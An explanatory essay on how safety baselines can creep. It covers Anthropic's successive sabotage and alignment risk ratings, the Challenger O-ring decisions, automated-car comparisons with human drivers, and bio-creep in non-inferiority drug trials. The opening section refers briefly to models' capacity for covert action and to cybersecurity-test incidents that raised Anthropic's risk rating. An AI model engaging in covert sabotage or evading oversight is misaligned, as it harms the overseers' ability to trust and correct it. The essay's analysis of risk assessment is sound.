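Anthropic compares its models with earlier ones and also gives an absolute rating for alignment risk. The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models in use that summer.

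| Date | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models in the Risk Report | Low |
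| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic concluded in April that risk had risen, but the main label remained "very low". Someone who read only the label would have missed the increase. A rating with a few broad categories can hide creep almost as well as a comparison with the previous system can, unless the developer also records changes within a category, as Anthropic did.

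Anthropic based its "very low" rating for Opus 5 on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, did not appear to have more worrying tendencies, and was not good enough at covert action to reduce confidence in the assessment, so it kept the rating from its earlier reports.

A few weeks later, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. It believed that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had also developed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but Anthropic did not give that model as the reason for the new rating.

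In September, Anthropic found no significant further increase from Mythos 5.1 and left the rating at "low". The rating had therefore risen between the July and September system cards, although Anthropic did not conclude in either that the new model was significantly riskier than its predecessors. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier assessments had changed, and a comparison between models would not have revealed that.

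In August, Anthropic found that one of the incidents, from January, had involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed the records, which came from tests where the model turned out to have internet access. Anthropic therefore could not have considered the incident when it rated Opus 4.6 in February, or in later assessments before August. Any later model judged against those assessments would have been compared with a baseline that left the incident out.

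The ratings are words, not probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much the risk rose. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely, or only that it is less sure of its previous estimate. Its explanation suggests that it is mainly less sure.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The Space Shuttle is the best-known case of an organisation treating an earlier success as grounds for accepting the same danger again. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The design did not allow for damage from hot gas, but engineers found erosion on a ring after the second flight, in 1981, and more damage after several later flights. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint. The Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

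The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that the standards in NASA's flight reviews had gradually become less strict. When the Shuttle had already flown with a problem, officials often accepted that as an argument for flying with it again.

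Feynman gave the example of a flight in January 1985, when a ring eroded to a depth of one third of its radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Nobody fully understood why the erosion varied, so the next flight could have suffered much worse damage.

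The 24 earlier flights were also weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, all 24 would still succeed about 29% of the time. Feynman found that risk estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The chance of 24 successes would be about 79% at 1 in 100 and almost 100% at 1 in 100,000, so the flight record could not show which estimate was closer.

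The forecast for Challenger's launch was also much colder than the temperature at any earlier launch. The coldest had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), and hot gas had got past the main seals on that flight. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

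In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had followed the required procedures for several years, and that managers breaking rules was not the main explanation for the accident. They examined each new sign of damage, found a technical reason to accept it, and recorded the decision. Each decision then became part of what they considered normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance".

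Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. In his view, managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had overruled engineers who recognised the danger. The meeting before the launch supports this view, since a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The years of recorded decisions fit Vaughan's account better, because many of the engineers had accepted the earlier damage.

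Both explanations may be right for different stages. Gradual acceptance explains why the Shuttle was still flying with a known fault in 1986, and pressure from management helps explain why it flew that morning. If Vaughan is right about the earlier years, conscientious people who document every decision can still let a standard slip, because they start each review from what they accepted in the last one.

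## Which human driver should an automated car be compared with?

Makers of automated cars can use human driving as a reference outside their own products. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that licensing an automated system is not justifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Engineers call this requirement a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving.

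The commission's long-term aim was to prevent harm completely. Until then, it would accept risks that the technology could not avoid, as long as the overall balance was positive. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that a computer driver be no less safe than a human one. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would meet their definition but not the commission's.

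In practice, nobody can measure a difference that small, and the human record varies from year to year. On German motorways, passenger cars covered between 591 million and 782 million kilometres per fatal collision, depending on the year. Two companies that developed the same system in different years could therefore face targets that differ by about a third. Some engineers propose averaging several years and adding a safety factor, so that the car must do clearly better than the average. This factor works in the opposite direction to the margin in a drug trial, which allows a new drug to be slightly worse than the existing one.

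### Three possible human drivers

The average driver is the most common baseline. This average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also reflects the cars people drive, which in the United States are about 12 years old on average, and the snow and dangerous rural roads they drive on. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car that drives only in fair weather on empty city streets. If its maker compares it with the national average, the car gets credit for easy conditions as well as for good driving.

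In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. An automated system that drove only on the turnpike, and had twice the death rate of human drivers there, would still look 60% safer if it were compared with human drivers on the most dangerous type of road.

Another candidate is someone driving a new car with driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. This is often the more realistic alternative. A taxi company that decides against automated cars will probably buy new human-driven cars rather than 12-year-old ones.

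UN and UK rules refer to a driver who is better than average. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, initially covered systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. It uses a "competent and careful" human driver as the reference for situations that its detailed requirements do not cover. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a similar standard, based on "careful and competent" drivers.

Suppose an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, and full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. A careful driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 32 metres. A distracted driver who takes 2 seconds needs about 53 metres and hits the obstacle. An automated car that also hit it would be no worse than the distracted driver but worse than the careful one.

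A standard based on a careful driver does not fall when ordinary people drive worse. But regulators cannot look up this driver's crash rate, so they have to decide how quickly the driver reacts and how hard the driver brakes. If regulators chose a reaction time of 1.5 seconds in the example, the careful driver would hit the obstacle too.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, distinguishes between comparing an automated car with how people actually drive and comparing it with how well a person could drive. It considers both comparisons legitimate, but adds that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make an automated car "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026) makes the same objection more bluntly in its headline, *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver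 safety bar*.

### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published results for two of these baselines. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes research with Swiss Re, a large company that insures other insurers. The two companies counted liability claims, which other people make when they hold Waymo responsible for damage or injury, over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They then estimated how many claims human drivers would have had over the same distance, using data from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving.

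Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury. The general driving population would have had 78 and 26, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

Waymo's summary doesn't give the expected number of claims for the newer cars, but the percentages imply it. If 9 claims are 86% fewer than expected, they are 14% of the expected number:

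9 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 64 property claims

2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 injury claims

Because the percentages are rounded, the true figures could be anywhere from about 62 to 67 and from 19 to 21.

| | Property claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| General driving population, expected | 78 | 26 |
| Drivers of 2018–2021 cars, expected | about 64 | about 20 |
| Waymo, actual | 9 | 2 |

Waymo passes both tests easily, so the choice of baseline makes little difference to its result. It would matter for a company with a worse safety record. A fleet with 70 property claims over the same distance would have 10% fewer than the general population but about 9% more than drivers of newer cars. Its owner could truthfully advertise it as safer than human drivers, although a customer would be better off in a newer car driven by a human.

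The result for injuries rests on only two claims, both still open when Waymo published the summary. If Waymo's long-run average were two claims per 25.3 million miles, the next 25.3 million could easily bring none or four. Four would still be 80% below the figure for newer cars, so Waymo's rate is probably lower, though the exact percentage is uncertain. Waymo also took part in the research, so this was not an independent test of its cars.

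The gap between 78 and 64 does not isolate the effect of driver assistance, because people who buy newer cars may differ in age, income or driving habits, and newer cars have other improvements too.

Trained drivers in Waymo's own cars had 0.55 injury claims per million miles over 14.4 million miles of manual driving to collect data, compared with 1.01 for the general population. At 0.55 claims per million miles, they would have had about 14 claims in 25.3 million miles. This is perhaps the closest there is to a measurement of a "competent and careful" driver, but the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 28 claims. That range includes the general population's result, but the two claims for Waymo's automated cars are below it.

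### How driver assistance changes the baseline

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of driver assistance by purpose in *Rinse and repeat*. Crash-avoidance features warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Convenience features take over part of the ordinary driving. They include adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane centring, which steers. A car that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring has partial automation, and its driver must still watch the road.

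There is good evidence that crash-avoidance features work. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings that cars with these features have significantly fewer of the relevant crashes than similar cars without them. As the features spread, human drivers should have fewer crashes, which would make a comparison with current drivers stricter than one with a baseline frozen at the old average. If all drivers eventually did as well as those in the 2018–2021 cars, they would have about 64 property claims over Waymo's distance. A rule that still used the old figure would allow an automated fleet 78, over a fifth more.

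The fleet average changes slowly because people keep cars for a long time. L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, assumed in its baseline that 7.5% of cars had automatic emergency braking. The share has probably risen since. But if owners replaced an equal part of the fleet each year and the average car was 12 years old, replacing the whole fleet would take about 24 years. At that rate, a feature added to every new car would reach a quarter of the fleet in six years. Even an average that regulators update every year therefore lags well behind new cars.

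This lag creates what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance in the existing fleet, and 80 in a new car with emergency braking. A company adds a computer driver to the new car, and crashes rise to 90. The company can report a 10% improvement over human drivers even though the computer has made the new car more dangerous, because the emergency braking prevents more crashes than the computer adds. Comparing with the 2018–2021 cars avoids much of this problem, and comparing with the same car under manual control would avoid more.

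Partial automation could instead worsen the human baseline, if it makes people less attentive. Reagan and colleagues lent two Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area, for four weeks each, and filmed how they drove on major highways. The cars had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to handle a phone or another object, or to take both hands off the wheel, when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

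In two of the three groups of drivers, the inattention grew as people got used to the system, while in the third it was common from the start. The third group had newer software with more urgent warnings, but its training had also emphasised the system's benefits, so the researchers could not say which difference mattered. They measured attention rather than crashes, and 29 people are too few to represent all drivers.

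Crash data on partial automation are less clear. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with it on than with it off. The cars were reportedly still much safer than the overall US fleet, which had fewer active safety features. With adaptive cruise control on its own, drivers leave more space and brake more gently, but they also do other things at the wheel more often.

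None of this establishes that people are losing the skill to drive. If they were, a baseline updated to match them would loosen. Suppose human drivers have 4.0 crashes per million miles today and 4.4 in ten years. An automated car with 4.2 would fail the comparison today and pass it in ten years without having improved. The evidence that crash avoidance makes the human baseline stricter is currently much stronger than the evidence that partial automation makes it looser.

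### New comparisons in 2026

Teoh and colleagues used a different measure from the insurance study, comparing Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human drivers' crashes in the same areas and years, excluding motorways. Automated-car companies must report even very minor incidents, but people often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

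Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The results differed by city:

| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

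The Austin figure is weak evidence because it rests on two Waymo crashes. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, mainly because the human crash rate was about half as high, though Waymo's own rate was also somewhat higher. Some of the gap between the human rates may come from different reporting thresholds, since Arizona counts a crash with $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000. Streetsblog USA also suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the smaller advantage in San Francisco.

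The human crash rate also changed over time. In Phoenix it rose 26%, from 4.42 crashes per million miles in 2021 to 5.55 in 2024. In San Francisco it fell 25%, from 2.72 in 2023 to 2.03 in 2024. An automated fleet with 5 crashes per million miles would have been worse than human drivers in Phoenix in 2021 but better in 2024, while a fleet with 2.4 in San Francisco would have gone from better to worse in a year. These changes were probably too fast to be caused mainly by new cars or declining driving skill, and could come from traffic, policing or reporting.

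Waymo's lead also depended on which year's human rate it was compared with. Its 2024 San Francisco rate of 1.41 was 31% below the human rate for that year and 48% below the 2023 rate.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an older study, compares driverless cars with professional drivers in San Francisco. It reports 15.5 crashes per million miles for human Uber drivers and 14.1 for driverless Waymo cars, a difference of only 9%. Driverless cars operated by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless service in 2023, had about 59 in one phase and 64 in another. These rates are much higher than in the IIHS study because they include very minor crashes, and driverless companies may have reported more of these than Uber drivers did. The large gap between Waymo and Cruise is a reason not to treat automated cars as one group. Teoh and colleagues also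 limit their conclusion to Waymo and the places where it was already driving.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Teoh called the results "encouraging signs for the future of driverless vehicles". The study is more independent than the one with Swiss Re, but the researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read such descriptions from many companies. Reports of where the cars made contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified only 7 of them, even though Jang had told it to judge by the contact alone. Human readers may do better, but companies can influence such judgments by how they describe a crash.

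Injury figures have a different problem, because driverless cars often travel with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but about half of its cars that crashed were empty. Jang found that 66% of human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with 28% of all driverless cars' crashes and 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers. He estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between the 66% and 28% figures. A city may reasonably count it as a benefit that an empty car spares people from injury, but this doesn't show that the computer drives better.

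Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. More data should help, because the IIHS study covers only about a quarter of the distance Waymo had driven by February 2026. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles that month, up from a reported 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

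### When automated cars become part of the average

So far, automated cars have hardly affected the human baseline. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo drove about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove. As automated cars drive a larger share of miles, "the average driver" could come to mean two different things.

If the average covers all cars on the road, it includes the automated ones. Let h be the human crash rate, a the automated rate and s the share of miles that automated cars drive. Then

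average rate = (1 − s)h + sa

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, automated cars have 1, and each group drives half the miles, so the average for all traffic is 2.5. A new company whose cars have 3 crashes per million miles would pass a comparison with human drivers but fail one with all traffic. The all-traffic average is the stricter standard when automated cars are safer than human drivers. If regulators had admitted many automated cars that were more dangerous than human drivers, the average would be more lenient, making it easier for similar cars to pass.

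Regulators could base the benchmark only on human drivers, but the people who still drive may not be typical of those who drove before. In another made-up case, careful people drive 90 million miles a year with 3 crashes per million, and reckless people drive 10 million with 15 per million. The human average is 4.2. If the careful drivers then take automated taxis for half of their miles, the human average rises to about 5.2, although nobody drives any worse. An automated fleet with 4.8 crashes per million miles would have failed before the change but would pass after it. If instead only the reckless drivers switched, and they stopped driving completely, the average would fall to 3.

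Automated cars also affect how often people crash. When a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, the crash counts in both records. If robotaxis often braked for no visible reason, they could raise the human crash rate, making it easier to beat. There is no sign of this yet in the IIHS data, where other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, but that figure comes from only 13 crashes and is consistent with no difference.

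Teoh and colleagues also warn that if robotaxis add to traffic, the extra miles could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people exposed to injury.

### Is a lower average enough?

Koopman and Widen think that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They want an automated car to meet six conditions:

- it causes no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions
- it does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups
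- it does not drive negligently
- its maker follows the industry's safety standards
- it complies with regulators' rules on specific dangers
- its maker deals with concerns about ethics and fairness

The second condition matters because an average can improve while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Goodall in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the technology, face more danger. A rule that automated cars must be no worse for any group of road users would prevent this, much as a regulator can require a new train system to be no worse on any type of accident.

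Current data are too limited to apply such a rule with confidence. In the IIHS study, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than human drivers'. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. The 68% reduction in all crashes doesn't show whether cyclists are safer.

The condition on negligence comes from how courts treat people. A driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian cannot avoid blame by pointing to 40 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver should not get this excuse either, even if its fleet halves deaths. They also want companies to report all crashes, not only those in which their cars were at fault, because a good driver avoids many crashes that would have been someone else's fault. The Swiss Re study mainly measured the company's responsibility, while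 the IIHS study counted crashes regardless of blame, so together they meet more of this demand than either does alone.

Industry standards are meant to help before a company has driven enough miles to show that its cars are safe. Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so a reliable comparison of deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. The company keeps changing its software during that time, and miles driven with an old version may not predict how the new one behaves. A faulty update could also cause many crashes at once across a fleet, which is unlikely to happen with human drivers. Following standards requires a company to look for such dangers in advance.

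The main argument against these extra conditions is that delay leads to more deaths. In a 2017 report, Kalra and Groves argued for introducing automated cars once they are even slightly safer than people, and popularised 10% as an example. If a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and automated cars could prevent 10% of them, each year of delay would lead to up to 1,000 avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can detect a 10% fall in deaths during the first years of use. They also object to exposing today's road users to more danger for the sake of future ones.

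They also expect the public to demand more than a small improvement. They cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which people found automated cars tolerable at four to five times the safety of human drivers, and broadly acceptable only at a hundred times. On the IIHS figures, Waymo is about three times as safe for all crashes and five times as safe for injury crashes. These ratios may not match what the people in Liu's study had in mind, but they suggest that Waymo is near the tolerable level and far from the broadly acceptable one.

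Experience partly supports the view that averages do not decide public acceptance. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to damage confidence and shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But public reaction is not always a good guide to safety, and a strict ban on shifting risk could keep out a car that would save 900 lives.

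Some of Koopman and Widen's conditions also give regulators a standard that does not change with human behaviour. Regulators objected when Tesla's software let cars roll through stop signs, and Tesla had to recall the cars. They did not need to compare the software with the average driver to do so. In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

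## What do long chains of comparison in medicine show?

Regulators have judged new drugs and medical devices against earlier ones for decades, so some chains of comparison are long enough to study. The evidence on drugs comes mostly from computer simulations and surveys of single trials. For devices, researchers can follow real chains, because US manufacturers have to name the earlier product they compare theirs with.

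### How a non-inferiority trial works

When a good treatment for a dangerous disease exists, doctors cannot ethically give patients a placebo instead. A company with a new drug therefore often tries to show in a trial that it is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Floyd, in *Issues in Clinical Trials of New Drugs for Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia*, told advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that essentially all trials of new antibiotics for this disease over two decades had used this design.

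Suppose a company tests a new antibiotic against an existing one for pneumonia, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends this margin for pneumonia caught outside hospital, and 12.5 points for pneumonia caught inside, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *updated guidance on clinical trials for antimicrobials*. The company gives each drug to 400 patients. The existing drug cures 320 (80%) and the new one cures 312 (78%). Allowing for chance, the new drug's true cure rate could plausibly be between 7.6 points lower and 3.6 points higher than the existing drug's. Even the low end is within the margin, so the new drug passes. With the same cure rates but only 100 patients in each group, the range would be from 13 points lower to 9 points higher, so the drug would fail.

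Regulators also want to know whether the new drug is better than a placebo, which nobody in this trial took. They have to work it out from two trials:

new drug's advantage over placebo = old drug's advantage over placebo − new drug's shortfall against the old drug

If the old antibiotic's cure rate was 30 percentage points higher than a placebo's when it was first tested, and the new one's is at most 7.6 points lower than the old one's, the new one should beat a placebo by at least 22 points.

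That calculation depends on constancy, the assumption that the old drug helps as much now as it did in its first trial. Suppose better hospital care now cures 65% of patients without any antibiotic, up from 50%. If the old drug still cures 80%, its advantage has shrunk from 30 points to 15, and the new drug's advantage could be as small as 7 points. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials* (2025) lists changes that can have this effect, including better care alongside the drug, a shift in the causes of a disease or in how doctors diagnose it, and a new dose of the old drug. The EMA also warns that care may have changed too much since an old trial for anyone to assume constancy.

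### Setting the margin

A margin should at least be smaller than the old drug's advantage over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass. But researchers can only estimate that advantage, and the estimate can be poor.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* works through a case from lung cancer. In an early trial, patients who did not get the drug docetaxel died at 1.78 times the rate of those who did, with a plausible range from 1.14 to 2.86. A later trial compared a newer drug, pemetrexed, with docetaxel. Depending on how its designers treated the earlier result, they could have justified very different margins:

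| Treatment of the earlier result | Highest death rate allowed for pemetrexed, relative to docetaxel |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, taken at face value | 1.78 times |
| Allowance for uncertainty; pemetrexed must keep half of docetaxel's effect | about 1.20 times |
| Low end of the plausible range | 1.14 times |
| Low end of the range; pemetrexed must keep half of that effect | about 1.07 times |

The first margin would allow a drug with no effect to pass. The last is so strict that, with the 400 deaths planned for the trial, patients on docetaxel would have had to die about 14% faster than those on pemetrexed before the trial could show that pemetrexed was not much worse. The evidence for docetaxel was too imprecise to support a margin that was both safe and easy to meet.

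Researchers often explain their non-inferiority margins poorly. In *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials*, Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017) examined 163 trials from five leading medical journals. In 58% of them, the published report gave no reason for the margin, and only 25% of the reports gave a reason that another researcher could reproduce. Applied Clinical Trials' *publicly funded non inferiority clinical trials reporting practices* reports a median margin of 8 percentage points for publicly funded UK trials that compared percentages. Of the 62 trials that justified their margin, 49 based it on what doctors would consider an important difference and 13 on statistical arguments. A doctor who accepts a loss of 8 points may not have considered that the next trial could allow another 8.

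### Simulated chains of drugs

Gladstone and Vach (2014) recount in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* that members of the US Congress worried about this, and that their concern prompted the Government Accountability Office to examine how the FDA used non-inferiority trials. The office's 2010 report covered 175 applications for new drugs from 2002 to 2009, of which 43 relied at least partly on such trials.

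The office found no bio-creep, but it defined bio-creep as a fall to the level of a placebo, so a series of drugs could lose three quarters of the original benefit without counting. Eight years is also a short time to find a chain of several drugs, since each has to reach the market before the next can be compared with it.

A simulation can run much longer chains, and the researchers know every drug's true effect because they set it. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson started each chain with a placebo trial of a drug whose true hazard ratio was 1.5, meaning that patients on the placebo had the event the trial counted, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each testing a randomly drawn new drug with 500 patients per group. A new drug passed if the data showed with confidence that it kept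 at least half of its comparator's effect. In the main version, it replaced the comparator only if its estimated effect was also higher than the comparator's.

They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of settings and called a drug ineffective if its true hazard ratio was 1.10 or less. The table gives the share of chains in which at least one ineffective drug won approval, when each trial stopped after 100 events:

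| New drugs on average | Constancy holds | Effects vary at random between trials | Effects decline steadily | Effects decline, and new drugs resemble the current comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the first drug (1.50) | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Slightly worse (1.36) | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 19.2% |
| Much worse (1.17) | 6.0% | 13.3% | 16.3% | 23.3% |

To make constancy fail, they assumed that only some patients could benefit from this class of drugs. In the version with a steady decline, that share fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as it might if patients who had already found an effective drug stopped volunteering. Two drugs look alike in patients neither can help, so a useless drug's disadvantage would look only about half as large in the last trial as in the first. The calculation still used the effect the comparator had shown in earlier trials.

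Bigger trials helped much less in this situation. In the bottom row, increasing the number of events from 100 to 500 cut the rate from 6.0% to 1.0% when constancy held, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when effects declined. Adding patients helps measure the difference between two drugs more precisely, but it doesn't correct an outdated figure for the older one.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that bio-creep was rare when constancy held and researchers used sound methods. But the last column suggests another important cause besides failures of constancy. In the first three columns, new drugs come from a fixed pool, so approving a poor drug does not make the next candidate worse, and the comparator's effect tended to go up and down instead of falling steadily. In the last column, the average new drug is as good as the current comparator, slightly worse or much worse, depending on the row. A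 drop in quality therefore carries over to later candidates, and in the middle row the rate is ten times as high as with a fixed pool.

This is closer to how companies often work, which is to modify a successful product. But the simulation only linked new drugs to the comparator when effects were also declining, so it cannot show how much the link would matter alone. The link had the opposite effect when new drugs varied widely in quality. In one such setting, the rate fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, probably because an unusually good drug raised the quality of later ones.

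### Trouble from the first trial

Chains that went wrong often began with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect. For the middle row with a steady decline, Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that the first trial had put the first drug's hazard ratio at 1.74 on average in chains where every approved drug was effective, and at 1.93 in chains that later let in an ineffective drug. The true value was 1.5. An overestimate at the start makes later approvals easier because each new drug is credited with part of that overestimate.

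The first ineffective drug also appeared late, typically in the ninth of the eleven trials and never before the fifth. Someone who checked only the first few trials would therefore have found no ineffective drugs. Chains with an ineffective drug averaged about seven approvals, compared with fewer than four in the rest.

Ignoring the uncertainty in the earlier trials led to ineffective drugs being approved far more often. In the most extreme case, with declining effects and new drugs slightly worse than the current comparator, 44% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug and 28% to the approval of one worse than a placebo. With the uncertainty properly included, the figures were still 23% and 13%.

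### Why a second simulation was more pessimistic

Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), however, found in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* that the risk of approving insufficiently effective drugs may be high even when constancy holds.

They disagreed mainly because they counted a different kind of failure. In their simulations, an approval counted as harmful if the drug kept less than a required share of the existing treatment's effect. They had in mind diseases such as pneumonia, where a patient who gets a weaker antibiotic loses the chance to take a better one. Suppose the best antibiotic cures 80% of patients, a new drug cures 60%, and 50% recover without treatment. The new drug is clearly better than a placebo, but a doctor who prescribes it instead of the best one leaves 20 more patients in every 100 uncured.

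Even within the first simulation, with the same drugs and the same trials, bio-creep was very rare by one definition and fairly common by the other. On the logarithmic scale that such trials use, a hazard ratio of 1.10 is about a quarter of the first drug's effect. In the middle row of the table, with constancy, 0.6% of chains approved a drug that weak. But about 5% of the later approved drugs kept less than half of the first drug's effect. Since each chain approved a little over two drugs after the first, there was roughly one such drug for every nine chains.

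Odem-Davis and Fleming traced the risk to three things that researchers can change: how they choose the comparator, how wide they make the margin, and whether they overestimate the comparator's effect. The choice of comparator made little difference in the first simulation, by Everson-Stewart and Emerson, but they counted only ineffective and harmful drugs. The choice matters more if the goal is to give patients something close to the best treatment. Suppose one antibiotic cures 85% of patients and an older one cures 75%. With a margin of 10 points, a drug that cures 70% can pass against the older antibiotic, although it is 15 points worse than the best one.

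### What happens in real trials

Aberegg and colleagues examined 163 trials from 2011 to 2016, which included 182 comparisons between a new treatment and an existing one. In these comparisons, new treatments were not generally worse than existing ones. The new treatment did better in 95 comparisons and worse in 87, and where the results were percentages, the average difference was almost exactly zero. Small trials that strongly favoured the existing treatment seemed to be missing, perhaps because nobody had published them, so the true balance may be somewhat less favourable to new treatments.

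The usual reporting rules favour new treatments. Under these rules, the new treatment counted as superior in all 28 comparisons where it was significantly better, but as inferior in only 4 of the 22 where it was significantly worse. Of the other 18, 15 counted as inconclusive and 3 as non-inferior. In a trial of antibiotics as an alternative to surgery for appendicitis, the failure rate was 27 percentage points higher with antibiotics. The result counted as inconclusive because the plausible range for that difference began slightly below the trial's non-inferiority margin of 24 points.

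An inconclusive result should not get a treatment accepted, so most of these cases would not start a chain. The three "non-inferior" ones could.

Results are worse in trials of reduced treatment, in which doctors compare a therapy with a shorter, weaker or simpler version of itself. Aberegg and colleagues' collection included 31 of these trials. Their follow-up analysis found that 78% of the comparisons with reduced treatment favoured the full version, while only 40% of the other comparisons favoured the older treatment. On average, outcomes were 2.5 points worse with reduced treatment than with the full version, while other new treatments did 0.7 points better than the older ones.

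One example is a trial that left out one drug at a time from a four-drug treatment for Hodgkin's lymphoma. Treatment failed about 12 percentage points more often without dacarbazine and about 4 points more often without bleomycin. Patients may well prefer a slightly less effective treatment if it spares them serious side effects. But because a reduced treatment is a modified copy of the one before it, the losses are likely to add up if it becomes standard and someone then tests a further reduction against it, as they did in the simulations where new drugs resembled a slightly better comparator.

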